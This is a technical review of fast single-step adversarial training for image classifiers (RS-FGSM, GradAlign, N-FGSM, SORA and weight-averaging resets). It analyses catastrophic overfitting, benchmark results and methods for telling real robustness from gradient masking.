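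The table doesn't quite support Wong and colleagues' claim that their method is as effective as PGD training. RS-FGSM matches the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported for a different network under a weaker attack. With the same speed-ups, PGD-7 training produces a network 4.6 points more robust than the best RS-FGSM network, almost the same gap as in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, but RS-FGSM reaches most of that robustness in less than a fifth of the time.

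Wong and colleagues trained networks to 45% robust accuracy in 6.3 minutes with RS-FGSM and 17.5 minutes with PGD-7. The original PGD training code would have taken 4,966 minutes, or nearly three and a half days, on their hardware. Most of the reduction in training time comes from the learning-rate schedule, half-precision arithmetic and a different network. With these changes in place, replacing PGD-7 with a single step cuts training time by less than a factor of three.

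On ImageNet, they trained a 50-layer ResNet with four graphics cards and compared it with free training.

| ε | Method | Clean images | PGD, 10 restarts | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | RS-FGSM | 60.90% | 43.43% | 12 hours |
| 2/255 | Free training | 64.37% | 43.28% | 52 hours |
| 4/255 | RS-FGSM | 55.45% | 30.18% | 12 hours |
| 4/255 | Free training | 60.42% | 31.08% | 52 hours |

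RS-FGSM and free training reach about the same robust accuracy, but RS-FGSM is 3 to 5 points less accurate on clean images. Half-precision arithmetic would also cut free training to 39 hours. The perturbation budgets here are an eighth to a quarter of the one Kurakin and colleagues used to train v3adv, so the results don't show that a random start would have made that network robust. One-step training failed at a budget of 16 in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, which suggests that it would not have.

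### What ten seeds reveal about one run

Tramèr and colleagues had also trained with a random start, and their network was not robust. To explain this, Wong and colleagues point to R+FGSM's more restricted start and shorter gradient step. They trained MNIST networks with every combination of the two starts and two step sizes at ε = 0.3, with ten seeds each. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of robust accuracy.

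| Start | Gradient step | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Corner of the half-size box (R+FGSM) | 0.15 | 34.58 ± 36.06% |
| Corner of the half-size box | 0.30 | 26.53 ± 32.48% |
| Uniform in the full box | 0.15 | 72.92 ± 10.40% |
| Uniform in the full box | 0.30 | 86.21 ± 0.75% |

In the first row, the standard deviation is larger than the mean of about 35%. Since accuracy can't be negative, some runs must have ended close to zero and others much higher. For example, four runs at 78% and six at 5% would give about the same mean and spread. R+FGSM training seems to work on some seeds and fail on others, so few networks have an accuracy near the mean.

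A single run, good or bad, is therefore very weak evidence about this method. The 18.0% that Tramèr and colleagues measured is well within the spread, and with another seed they might have reported a robust network and drawn the opposite conclusion. The inconsistency is still a serious fault for anyone who wants to rely on the training method, and the spread of only 0.75 points in the last row may matter as much as the higher mean.

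Even with ten seeds, the means in the first two rows are each uncertain by 10 or 11 points, so the apparent harm from the longer step could easily be chance. The uniform start adds 38 points with the shorter step, and using the longer step with that start adds another 13. Both gains are larger than chance would explain.

The paper's formula for the R+FGSM start omits the sign function, so it is also slightly uncertain what the first two rows tested. If the code contained the same mistake, those networks didn't train on R+FGSM at all. But the paper's table labels the start "Hypercube", and Wong and colleagues' explanation of the failure assumes the correct version, so the error is probably only in the formula.

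### Exact verification on MNIST

Since PGD relies on gradients, high accuracy under PGD could still result from gradient masking. Wong and colleagues ruled this out for one small network by computing its robustness exactly. The network has two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, and a layer of 100 units. They trained it once with RS-FGSM and once with 40-step PGD, both at ε = 0.3.

The method, mixed-integer linear programming, turns the search for an adversarial example into a set of linear constraints with some yes-or-no variables. A typical unit in such a network outputs $y = \max(0, z)$, where $z$ is a weighted sum of its inputs. If $z$ can range from a negative number $l$ to a positive number $u$ within the box, the constraints

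$$y \ge 0, \quad y \ge z, \quad y \le u\,a, \quad y \le z - l(1-a), \quad a \in \{0, 1\}$$

reproduce the unit exactly. With $a = 1$ they force $y = z$, and with $a = 0$ they force $y = 0$. A solver then either finds a permitted change that makes the network misclassify the image or proves that none exists.

| Training | PGD, ε = 0.1 | Exact, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 97.66% | 96.7% | 89.90% |
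| RS-FGSM | 97.53% | 96.8% | 88.77% |

The solver covers the whole box without following the loss gradient, so misleading gradients can't make it miss adversarial examples. If the RS-FGSM network had masked its gradients at ε = 0.1, its measured accuracy would have been much higher with PGD than with the solver. The difference is only 0.7 points, no larger than for the PGD-trained network. One-step training can therefore produce real robustness, at least in this case.

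But ε = 0.1 is only a third of the training budget, and robustness in the smaller box is little evidence of robustness in the rest of the larger one. At ε = 0.3, the verification problem was too large to solve in a reasonable time. A larger box widens the range of each $z$, so more units could be either on or off. Each such unit adds a yes-or-no variable, which in the worst case doubles the number of combinations. Larger networks have the same problem, and Wong and colleagues could not verify their CIFAR-10 or ImageNet networks in this way.

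### Do training examples have to span the box?

Wong and colleagues argue that adversarial training needs examples from the entire box of allowed perturbations. FGSM from zero and R+FGSM with α = ε/2 change each pixel only by −ε, 0 or ε, so the network never trains on the values in between. Wong and colleagues suggest that the network becomes robust only at the values it has trained on. Starting FGSM from a uniformly random point in the box also produces the values in between.

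Their experiments give this some support. In the MNIST table, both corner starts leave each pixel with only a few possible changes, and both uniform starts allow a continuous range. On CIFAR-10, the 16/255 step puts every pixel back at the edge of the box, and training with it fails. They also attacked a collapsed CIFAR-10 network with PGD and found that more of the successful changes lay between zero and the edge than when they attacked a robust network.

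Free training is a problem for this explanation. In the published algorithm, each pixel's perturbation starts at zero, moves by ε at each step, and is clipped to between −ε and ε. It can therefore only be −ε, 0 or ε, except where the pixel reaches its minimum or maximum brightness. R+FGSM has the same three values, yet free training gives about 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Starting FGSM from the previous batch's perturbation has the same restriction if the first batch starts from zero, and it gives 42%. The values available to each pixel therefore can't be the whole explanation, and later researchers have proposed others.

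### Tests with other attacks

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that counts an image as fooled if any of them succeeds. Three use gradients in different ways, while the fourth, Square Attack, searches at random and needs only the network's outputs. The paper tested dozens of published defences, including these:

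| Network | ε | Accuracy first reported | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-trained, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| RS-FGSM, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 46.06% | 43.21% |
| Free training, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 46.19% | 41.47% |
| Wang and Zhang (2019), two CIFAR-10 networks | 8/255 | 58.6% and 66.9% | 29.35% and 26.93% |
| PGD-trained, MNIST | 0.3 | 89.62% | 88.50% |
| RS-FGSM, MNIST | 0.3 | 88.77% | 82.93% |

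The CIFAR-10 network trained with RS-FGSM loses about 3 points of accuracy, the same as the PGD-trained one. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, leaves the RS-FGSM network with 53.32% accuracy when run alone, 10 points more than the best gradient attack does. The network's gradients are therefore evidently useful to an attacker, and this is the best evidence that gradient masking didn't cause the CIFAR-10 result.

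The two networks by Wang and Zhang appear to come from *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, since the 66.9% matches its best result against a 20-step attack. That paper notes that its training makes gradients very small, which hinders gradient-based attacks. The networks combined one-step training with perturbed labels, and AutoAttack did not test the version without perturbed labels, so the collapse doesn't show that the random start failed.

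On MNIST at ε = 0.3, where exact verification couldn't be done, the RS-FGSM-trained network loses nearly 6 percentage points of accuracy and the PGD-trained network loses about one. The tested network had 98.50% accuracy on clean images, while Wong and colleagues reported 99.20%, so it may come from a different training run, and some of the 6-point loss could be variation between runs.

Schwinn, Raab and Eskofier (2020), in *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks*, call the claims for FGSM-based training misleading. They trained small networks with RS-FGSM at ε = 4/255 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale clothing images. The networks kept 58% accuracy under 50-step PGD but only 2% under SPSA, an attack that estimates a useful direction from the network's outputs without computing gradients. This gap is clear evidence of gradient masking. It is an average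 over ten training runs, so one unlucky seed can't explain it.

Their result shows that robustness to PGD after RS-FGSM training can be almost entirely false, but not that it usually is. On CIFAR-10, networks they trained with a variant that leaves out the clipping kept 50% accuracy under the more damaging of the two attacks. Their Fashion-MNIST networks also differed from those of Wong and colleagues in architecture, optimiser and dataset, and the experiment doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

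In a more recent comparison, *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), the method works on average but is still inconsistent. Pan and Yao trained CIFAR-10 networks for 100 epochs with more than twenty methods, using three seeds each, and kept the version of each network that did best against PGD on a validation set. Under AutoAttack, RS-FGSM averaged 43.09 ± 5.33% accuracy, compared with 37.28 ± 0.30% for FGSM without a random start and 44.33 ± 0.08% for PGD training. PGD training reached 50.49% with weight averaging, which evaluates the network using a running average of its past weights. Pan and Yao write that they used weight averaging for every method, yet they list PGD training both with and without it. If their RS-FGSM networks also used it, 50.49% is the fairer comparison, and RS-FGSM trails PGD training by about 7 points instead of one. RS-FGSM took 32 minutes to train, and PGD took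 nearly two hours.

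## Why does single-step training collapse even with a random start?

After single-step training has seemed to work for many epochs, catastrophic overfitting can destroy nearly all of a network's robustness within one epoch. This collapse is gradient masking that sets in during training, and a random start makes it less likely but doesn't prevent it. Researchers have proposed several explanations since 2020, but none fits all the experiments.

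### What a collapse looks like

In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18, a small residual network, on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255. Around epoch 23, its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Gradient alignment, which is 1 for a linear loss, fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. Until then, the average loss under PGD had been at most 5% above the loss under FGSM, so the single-step attack had been close to maximizing the loss.

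With a random start, single-step training collapses only at larger perturbation budgets. In CIFAR-10 experiments, plain FGSM training worked up to ε = 6/255 and RS-FGSM up to 9/255, but at 10/255 RS-FGSM ended with 0% robust accuracy. Stopping before the collapse preserves some robustness, but less than PGD training achieves. At 16/255, RS-FGSM with early stopping reached 22.24% robust accuracy, while 10-step PGD training reached 30.65%.

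The limit isn't sharp. *Make Some Noise* (De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) reports that RS-FGSM already fails at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, with a similar network and training schedule. The limit also depends on the data. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that RS-FGSM ended at 0% at 8/255. On ImageNet at 6/255, the random start seemed to do harm, since RS-FGSM collapsed after about three epochs and ended at 0.1%, while plain FGSM kept 20.6%. They did not repeat the ImageNet runs with other seeds, so that result could be due to chance.

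### Corners are enough if the attack takes ten steps

Wong and colleagues suggested that a random start works because it spreads the training examples over the whole box. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running 10-step PGD and then pushing every pixel of the finished perturbation out to −ε or +ε, so that the network trained only on corners of the box. Robust accuracy averaged 50.64% over five seeds, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. Plain FGSM, which also trains only on corners, ended at 0.00%.

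A network can therefore become robust without training on the interior of the box, as long as the attack finds harmful corners. But this only shows that variety is unnecessary for a ten-step attack. Training can weaken a single-step attack more easily, and varied starting points might still help it.

### How a random start shortens the perturbation

Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that the random start helps by shortening the perturbation, which makes FGSM's linear approximation more accurate. To check this on real networks, they took perturbations that changed every pixel by ε and undid the change at some of the pixels. The largest change to any pixel stayed at ε, but the approximation error fell with the perturbation's Euclidean length.

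Their Lemma 1 gives the length of an RS-FGSM perturbation. Take a pixel whose gradient is positive. The noise η is uniform between −ε and ε, so after a step of size α the pixel is uniformly distributed between α − ε and α + ε, and clipping brings everything above ε back to ε. This happens with probability α/2ε. The mean square of the final change is therefore

$$\frac{\alpha}{2\varepsilon}\,\varepsilon^2 + \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\int_{\alpha-\varepsilon}^{\varepsilon} x^2\,dx = -\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}.$$

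A negative gradient gives the same result by symmetry. Summing the expected squared change over all pixels and taking the square root gives an upper bound on the perturbation's average Euclidean length, because the average of a square root is never more than the square root of the average. The root-mean-square change per pixel is about 0.82ε for α = ε, 0.89ε for α = 1.25ε, and exactly ε for α = 2ε. A step of 2ε therefore makes the perturbation as long as FGSM's, which fits the collapse that Wong and colleagues saw with a step of 16/255 at ε = 8/255.

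The derivation assumes that the noise on a pixel is uniform whichever way the gradient points, which is strictly true only if the noise doesn't affect the gradient's sign. If the gradient always pointed away from the original image, a step of α = ε would take every pixel to the edge of the allowed range, and the random start wouldn't shorten the perturbation. The claim that a random start is "guaranteed" to reduce the perturbation is therefore too strong, although it should hold well while the loss is close to linear.

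If the perturbation's length matters most, a shorter FGSM step should work as well as noise. At ε = 8/255, the recommended RS-FGSM perturbation is about as long as an FGSM step of 7/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with that step, starting from the unperturbed image, and got 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% for RS-FGSM and 36.35% for FGSM with the full step. At this ε, noise therefore had almost no advantage over a slightly shorter step, though all three figures come from training with early stopping, which would hide a late collapse.

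### Size does not explain R+FGSM

R+FGSM training was very inconsistent in Wong and colleagues' MNIST experiment, although by this argument it should be safe. R+FGSM perturbations are shorter than RS-FGSM's. With α = ε/2, their root-mean-square change is only about 0.71ε, a figure that isn't in the paper but follows from the same reasoning as the lemma.

Applying the calculation to all four of their combinations gives this table, in order of size.

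| Start | Gradient step | Root-mean-square change | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform in the full box | 0.15 | 0.66ε | 72.92 ± 10.40% |
| Corner of the half-size box (R+FGSM) | 0.15 | 0.71ε | 34.58 ± 36.06% |
| Corner of the half-size box | 0.30 | 0.79ε | 26.53 ± 32.48% |
| Uniform in the full box | 0.30 | 0.82ε | 86.21 ± 0.75% |

The longest perturbation gave the best and most consistent results, while the two corner starts did badly with perturbations of intermediate size. The sizes are approximate, because most pixels in an MNIST digit are black and can't get any darker. Even so, the kind of start rather than the size predicts the outcome here. Wong and colleagues' explanation fits this table better, although the corner experiment with PGD is evidence against it holding in general.

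The lemma also measures length from the original image, while RS-FGSM and R+FGSM compute their gradient at the noisy image and rely on it from there to the final image. That distance is ε/2 per pixel for R+FGSM, about 0.95ε after clipping for RS-FGSM with α = 1.25ε, and ε for plain FGSM. By this measure, RS-FGSM has hardly any advantage over plain FGSM, and R+FGSM should have the most accurate approximation of the three.

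### Penalising gradients that change direction

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tried to prevent the collapse directly. Their method, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the FGSM training loss:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(x, y),\, \nabla_x L(x+\eta, y)\big)\Big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-\varepsilon, \varepsilon).$$

The penalty is zero when the gradient points in the same direction throughout the box, and it ignores the gradient's size. Training therefore now penalizes a network whose loss curves close to an image, as it did in Tramèr and colleagues' plots.

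At ε = 8/255, FGSM with GradAlign reached 47.58% robust accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.10% for RS-FGSM and 50.04% for 10-step PGD training. At 16/255, GradAlign reached 28.88%, compared with 0.00% for RS-FGSM and 33.24% for PGD training. AutoAttack lowered the GradAlign results to 44.54% and 20.56%. The drop at 8/255 is similar to AutoAttack's usual effect on robust networks, so the GradAlign penalty doesn't seem to have merely hidden the collapse from PGD.

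The GradAlign intervention is better evidence than the correlation between alignment and robustness, because it shows that keeping the gradients aligned can keep the network robust. However, *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports three GradAlign runs on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, all of which collapsed. The weight λ may explain why these results differ from Andriushchenko and Flammarion's, since they also saw collapses at 16/255 when they set it too low.

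GradAlign's penalty contains gradients, so updating the weights requires differentiating through a gradient computation. This makes training about three times slower than plain FGSM. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, Pan and Yao measured ten hours for GradAlign and eight for PGD training, which GradAlign is meant to replace.

The same experiments also suggest that a network doesn't have to be very expressive to mask its gradients. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, and it collapsed too. One filter had become an edge detector that amplifies pixel noise, so a small random change to the image switched many of the network's units on or off, which changed the gradient's direction. When they set this filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find such a filter in deep networks.

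### More noise instead of less

De Jorge and colleagues point out that in R+FGSM and RS-FGSM the noise and the gradient step share one budget, so more noise leaves less room for the step. They treat the noise as data augmentation instead, meaning a random change to the training image that doesn't count as part of the attack. Their method, N-FGSM, is

$$x' = x + \eta, \qquad x^{adv} = x' + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x'} L(x', y)), \qquad \eta \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-2\varepsilon, 2\varepsilon).$$

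Training does not clip perturbed inputs back to the ε-box, so a pixel can move by as much as 3ε. Attacks used to test the finished network must still stay within the ε budget.

N-FGSM matched or exceeded GradAlign on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set with a hundred classes) and SVHN, with about a third of the computation. When de Jorge and colleagues restored the clipping at ε = 8/255, robust accuracy dropped, and more noise lowered it further. Without clipping, training at larger ε collapsed unless the noise was strong enough.

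These results are hard to reconcile with the size explanation, because more noise made the perturbation longer and still prevented the collapse. If the noise and the gradient's sign are independent, the root-mean-square change in N-FGSM is $\sqrt{7/3}\,\varepsilon$, or about 1.53ε, which is 1.7 times that of RS-FGSM. The gradient step from the noisy image is exactly as long as in plain FGSM. De Jorge and colleagues suggest that strong noise smooths the loss around each image, and their plots of the loss after N-FGSM training look similar to those after GradAlign.

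Randomness isn't always necessary, since a shorter deterministic step did as well as RS-FGSM at 8/255 and PGD training can work without a random start. But a shorter step only trains the network on a smaller box of perturbations. Strong noise with a full-length step also works at the larger budgets where RS-FGSM fails, and at those budgets the noise seems to do more than change the length of the perturbation.

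### One hundred batches

Most of these experiments measured robustness once per epoch, too rarely to show how a collapse unfolds. Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and saved its weights every 100 batches, less than a third of an epoch. Robustness collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 in all three runs.

| Measurement | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% |
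| Accuracy on clean images | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine between the training attack and a PGD attack | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The usual training metrics wouldn't reveal the collapse, since clean accuracy and accuracy under FGSM both improve. A short multi-step attack is just as misleading. Robust accuracy measured using PGD with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86%, while PGD-10 broke the network. Three such steps don't cover the whole perturbation budget, but that was also true before the collapse, so the rise must come from a change in the network, which now masks its gradients enough to defeat a three-step attack.

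More frequent measurements in the same study show that the collapse is less sudden than it looks. The cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before PGD accuracy dropped. Images also failed at different times. Of the images that the network initially classified correctly under attack, 16% failed at least 100 batches before the typical one. Images classified by a narrow margin tended to fail first.

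### Do the weights drift, or does training push them?

Pan explains the collapse as a drift of the weights in directions that barely affect the training loss. The gradient in these directions is close to zero, so random variation between batches can move the weights a long way. Training doesn't correct the drift, because the training loss barely changes as robustness falls. The main evidence comes from measurements along the straight-line path between robust and collapsed weights. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along this path, but robust accuracy fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value, mostly in the last 40% of the path.

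The loss may be less flat than a 7.5% change makes it seem. The training used label smoothing, which lowers the correct class's target probability from 1 and gives the rest to the other classes. With the amount used, even a perfect network has a loss of roughly 1.5, and a network that rates all ten classes as equally likely has a loss of 2.3, so the useful range is about 0.8. If the measured loss included the smoothing, as the training loss did, a 7.5% change is between a seventh and a fifth of that range.

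The path also began at an average of past weights, not the raw weights from before the collapse, so it doesn't directly show whether the training loss fell during the collapse. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, accuracy under FGSM doubled, which would normally come with a considerably lower loss. If collapsed weights do have a lower training loss, then training pushes the network towards masking, as Tramèr and colleagues' degenerate minimum implies, whereas if the loss is the same, the network only drifts there.

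Pan's paper attributes a "persistent bias" to the drift in plain FGSM training, but assumes no such bias in the method to which it applies its remedy. The detailed measurements come from plain FGSM training, while the remedy was shown to work on the other method, so the evidence for undirected drift is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

### Going back to averaged weights

The remedy uses a running average of the weights, which Pan updates after every batch:

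$$\bar{w} \leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar{w} + 0.0005\,w.$$

If the drift has no consistent direction, averaging should cancel most of it. The averaged network kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD-10 throughout the event. Some of this is delay, since 100 batches replace only about 5% of the average. But in 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs from the FastAT Benchmark, the averaged network collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four runs and did not collapse within 100 epochs in the other seven. Delay alone would not explain gaps that long.

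The rule is to check PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images after each epoch and replace the current weights with the averaged weights if accuracy is more than 8 percentage points below its best. Pan added this rule to a single-step method that also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. The method's training attack starts with the same noise as R+FGSM at α = ε/2, then takes a full step and clips.

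Without the reset rule, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, ending at about 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. With the rule, four runs averaged 50.45% and none collapsed, but resets occurred in only one of them. Another run that had collapsed without the rule finished at 50.40% with it, although it never triggered a reset. Pan notes that adding measurements to the code changes the random numbers, and therefore which runs collapse, so some of the improvement may be due to chance.

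A separate control gives better evidence that the reset itself helps. Resetting once at a fixed epoch, just before a known collapse, rescued a run, which ended at 49.99%. Timing is critical, because with a threshold of 10 points instead of 8, the reset came one epoch later, when the average was already damaged, and the run ended at 7.94%.

The remedy doesn't fix plain FGSM training, where the average also deteriorates and the resets reached only 38.34%. Pan also acknowledges that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. In one failed run, PGD-10 accuracy stayed high on the held-out images while robustness on the test images disappeared, and this rule would miss such a failure.

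### A hidden signal in the attack

A backdoor is a weakness that an attacker plants by adding a small pattern, or trigger, to some training images. The network learns to respond to the trigger and otherwise behaves normally. Zhao and colleagues argue that catastrophic overfitting works similarly. In their view, FGSM perturbations come to contain a faint pattern specific to each class, and the network uses this pattern to classify attacked images instead of becoming robust.

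This resembles label leaking, which Kurakin and colleagues described in 2016. It differs from the view that the attack has become harmless, because a trigger would give the network useful information. To test the idea, Zhao and colleagues computed the average perturbation for each class and penalised the network when individual perturbations came close to that average. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255, final accuracy under PGD-10 was 0.00% with ordinary RS-FGSM training and 33.99% with the penalty added.

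The test shows that the penalty prevents the collapse, but it may do so for another reason, such as making the perturbations more varied. Zhao and colleagues' accuracy figures don't clearly support a trigger either. If FGSM images contained extra information about the class, the collapsed network should classify them better than images with only random noise, but it classified 83.16% of the noisy images correctly and 76.62% of the FGSM images. Accuracy was no higher on FGSM images with a second architecture or on CIFAR-100. On the training images, however, they report accuracy on attacked images at least as high as on noisy ones, so the network may have learned a signal that doesn't carry over well to new images.

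They also found that collapsed networks contain some unusually large weights, and added a penalty that grows steeply when a weight is far from the average size in its layer. With this penalty, all three RS-FGSM runs at 16/255 stayed stable and ended with 15.70% accuracy under AutoAttack. The usual penalty on all large weights did not work. They suspect that the network recognises the trigger mainly through the unusual weights.

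Pan's results suggest that the damage is more widespread. Resetting the most-changed parts of a collapsed network to their earlier values raised PGD-10 accuracy from 4.3% to only 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. The two studies used different budgets and divided up the weights differently, so both findings could hold for the networks tested.

### Overfitting to one step length

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, took a collapsed network trained at ε = 8/255 and tested it with FGSM steps of many lengths, including negative ones that go against the gradient. The network did well at 6/255 but badly at 2/255. It also did badly at −6/255, although a step against the gradient ought to lower the loss. They call this epsilon overfitting, meaning that the network resists steps of certain lengths but is vulnerable to lengths in between.

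This makes part of Wong and colleagues' argument plausible again, because varied step lengths would test the network at points that training currently misses. It fits the corner experiment if variety matters mainly for attacks that use one gradient.

SORA adjusts the step to the curvature of the loss. Training already computes one gradient at the starting point for the attack and another at the attacked image for the weight update. Comparing the two shows how much the slope changes between those points and needs almost no extra computation. The cosine similarity between the gradients began to fall about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated.

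To set the step, SORA divides the slope along the attack direction at the attacked image by the slope at the start, and keeps a running average $v$ of this ratio. On a linear loss, $v$ is 1. If the slope falls steadily, it reaches zero after a distance proportional to $1/(1-v)$, which gives the rule

$$\alpha^* = \min\Big(2\varepsilon,\; \frac{0.02}{1-v}\Big)$$

for $v$ below 1. At ε = 8/255, the step stays at its maximum of 16/255 as long as $v$ is above about 0.68, and falls to roughly 5/255 when $v$ is 0. Each pixel then receives a random step between zero and α\*, on top of a uniform random start, with no clipping to the ε-box.

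Teymourian and colleagues found that SORA used the maximum step almost throughout training on CIFAR-10, so adjusting the step size did little there. The root-mean-square change at the maximum step is about 1.29ε if noise and gradient are independent. SORA is therefore a second method that avoids collapse while using longer perturbations than plain FGSM.

The adjustment matters more on PathMNIST, a set of medical images with fine textures. After training at 8/255, accuracy under AutoAttack was 35.54% with SORA and 1.90% with N-FGSM. Removing the adjustment from SORA lowered PGD-10 accuracy from 45.56% to 17.23%. Removing the random choice of step for each pixel lowered it only to 45.35%, which suggests that a suitable step length matters much more than variation between pixels. N-FGSM's low accuracy also shows that strong noise doesn't always prevent collapse, at least with the settings that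 work on CIFAR-10.

### How fast methods compare with multi-step training

The FastAT Benchmark of Pan and Yao trains every method with the same network, schedule and data at ε = 8/255. The table gives average accuracy under AutoAttack. Among the methods, FGSM-PGI starts each attack from perturbations made earlier in training, LIET removes information about the labels during training, and NuAT penalises differences between the outputs on clean and perturbed images. The row for averaged-weight resets comes from Pan, who used the same protocol.

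| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Minutes on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% | 33 |
| RS-FGSM | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% | 32 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% | 32 |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% | 94 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% | 26.29% | 19.55% | 44 |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% | 43 |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% | 49 |
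| Resets to averaged weights | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% | 63 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% | 117 |

The best fast methods are now within about half a percentage point of PGD training on all three datasets, and take roughly 40% to 55% as long on CIFAR-10. N-FGSM takes as long as RS-FGSM and is 2 to 5 points more robust, so a plain uniform start within the ε-box is no longer a good choice by this measure. NuAT is among the best methods on CIFAR-10 but the worst on the other two datasets, so a method's ranking on one dataset is a poor guide to its ranking on another.

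The benchmark understates how often training collapses, because Pan and Yao test the best version of each network, which usually comes from before a collapse. This is why plain FGSM scores 37.28% on CIFAR-10, even though Pan found that it collapsed in all three runs under the same protocol. The averages also come from only three or four seeds, and Pan and Yao co-wrote the LIET paper. Some differences, such as LIET's lead of 0.11 points over PGD training on Tiny-ImageNet, are too small to show which method is better.

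## How can real robustness be told from gradient masking?

A robust accuracy is the result of one particular attack, and a network's accuracy in the worst case can be far lower. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call the difference obscurity. Write $L(\theta)$ for the highest loss within the budget, averaged over images, and $\hat{L}(\theta, f)$ for the average loss that an attack $f$ reaches. Then

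$$\text{Obscurity}(\theta, f) = L(\theta) - \hat{L}(\theta, f).$$

Nobody can compute the first term for a large network, but any stronger attack gives a lower bound on the difference. Measured in error rates, v3adv's obscurity to Step-LL is at least 38 percentage points, because its error rate was that much higher under R+Step-LL than under Step-LL. Researchers have several tests for a large obscurity, but each can give misleading results.

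### Defences that hide their gradients by design

FGSM training can teach a network misleading gradients by accident. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied defences whose construction makes the gradients useless, and called these obfuscated gradients. Of nine defences from the machine learning conference ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, seven relied on the effect. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Obfuscated gradients came in three kinds, shown here with one defence each at ε = 0.031:

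| Kind | Cause | Defence | Accuracy claimed | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shattered | a component without a useful derivative | encoding pixels as strings of 0s and 1s, plus adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Stochastic | random choices at test time | random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| Vanishing or exploding | a very long chain of computation | PixelDefend, which moves an image towards what a generative model finds likely | 46% | 9% |

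Against random choices, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. Against a component $g$ without a useful derivative, the attacker runs $g$ normally in the forward pass and replaces it with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. This is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). If $g$ returns roughly what it receives, as an image cleaner does, the attacker can simply leave it out of the backward pass:

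$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z = g(x)}.$$

The two defences that didn't obfuscate their gradients were both forms of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy below 47%, and they note that Mądry and colleagues had already run all the relevant tests on it. A network can evidently have useful gradients and still not be very robust, since the other defence, cascade adversarial training, kept only about 15% accuracy at half the perturbation limit, where PGD training kept over 70%.

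Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of gradient masking: one-step attacks do better than multi-step attacks, black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks, attacks with an unlimited perturbation budget don't always succeed, random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss, and a larger budget doesn't help the attacker. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues include these among many other checks, but warn that the items on their list are "neither necessary nor sufficient". They say that even PGD training doesn't satisfy every item.

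### One step against many steps

A multi-step attack can do anything a one-step attack can. If it does worse, it has probably got stuck or its steps are too long. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss after each step to find out which.

Networks trained with FGSM don't show this sign. On v3adv, Iter-LL is far more effective than Step-LL, as it should be. It is tempting to treat the size of that gap as the evidence instead, but ordinary curvature also produces a gap. Suppose an image has two pixels, which the attacker can change by $z_1$ and $z_2$, each between −1 and 1, and that the loss rises by

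$$z_1 + 0.2\,z_2 - z_1 z_2.$$

Both slopes are positive at the image, so FGSM moves to (1, 1), where the loss has risen by only 0.2. I-FGSM with steps of 0.25 also raises both pixels at first, but the second slope then turns negative, so it lowers the second pixel from there on. After six steps it reaches (1, −1), where the loss has risen by 1.8, the maximum in the box.

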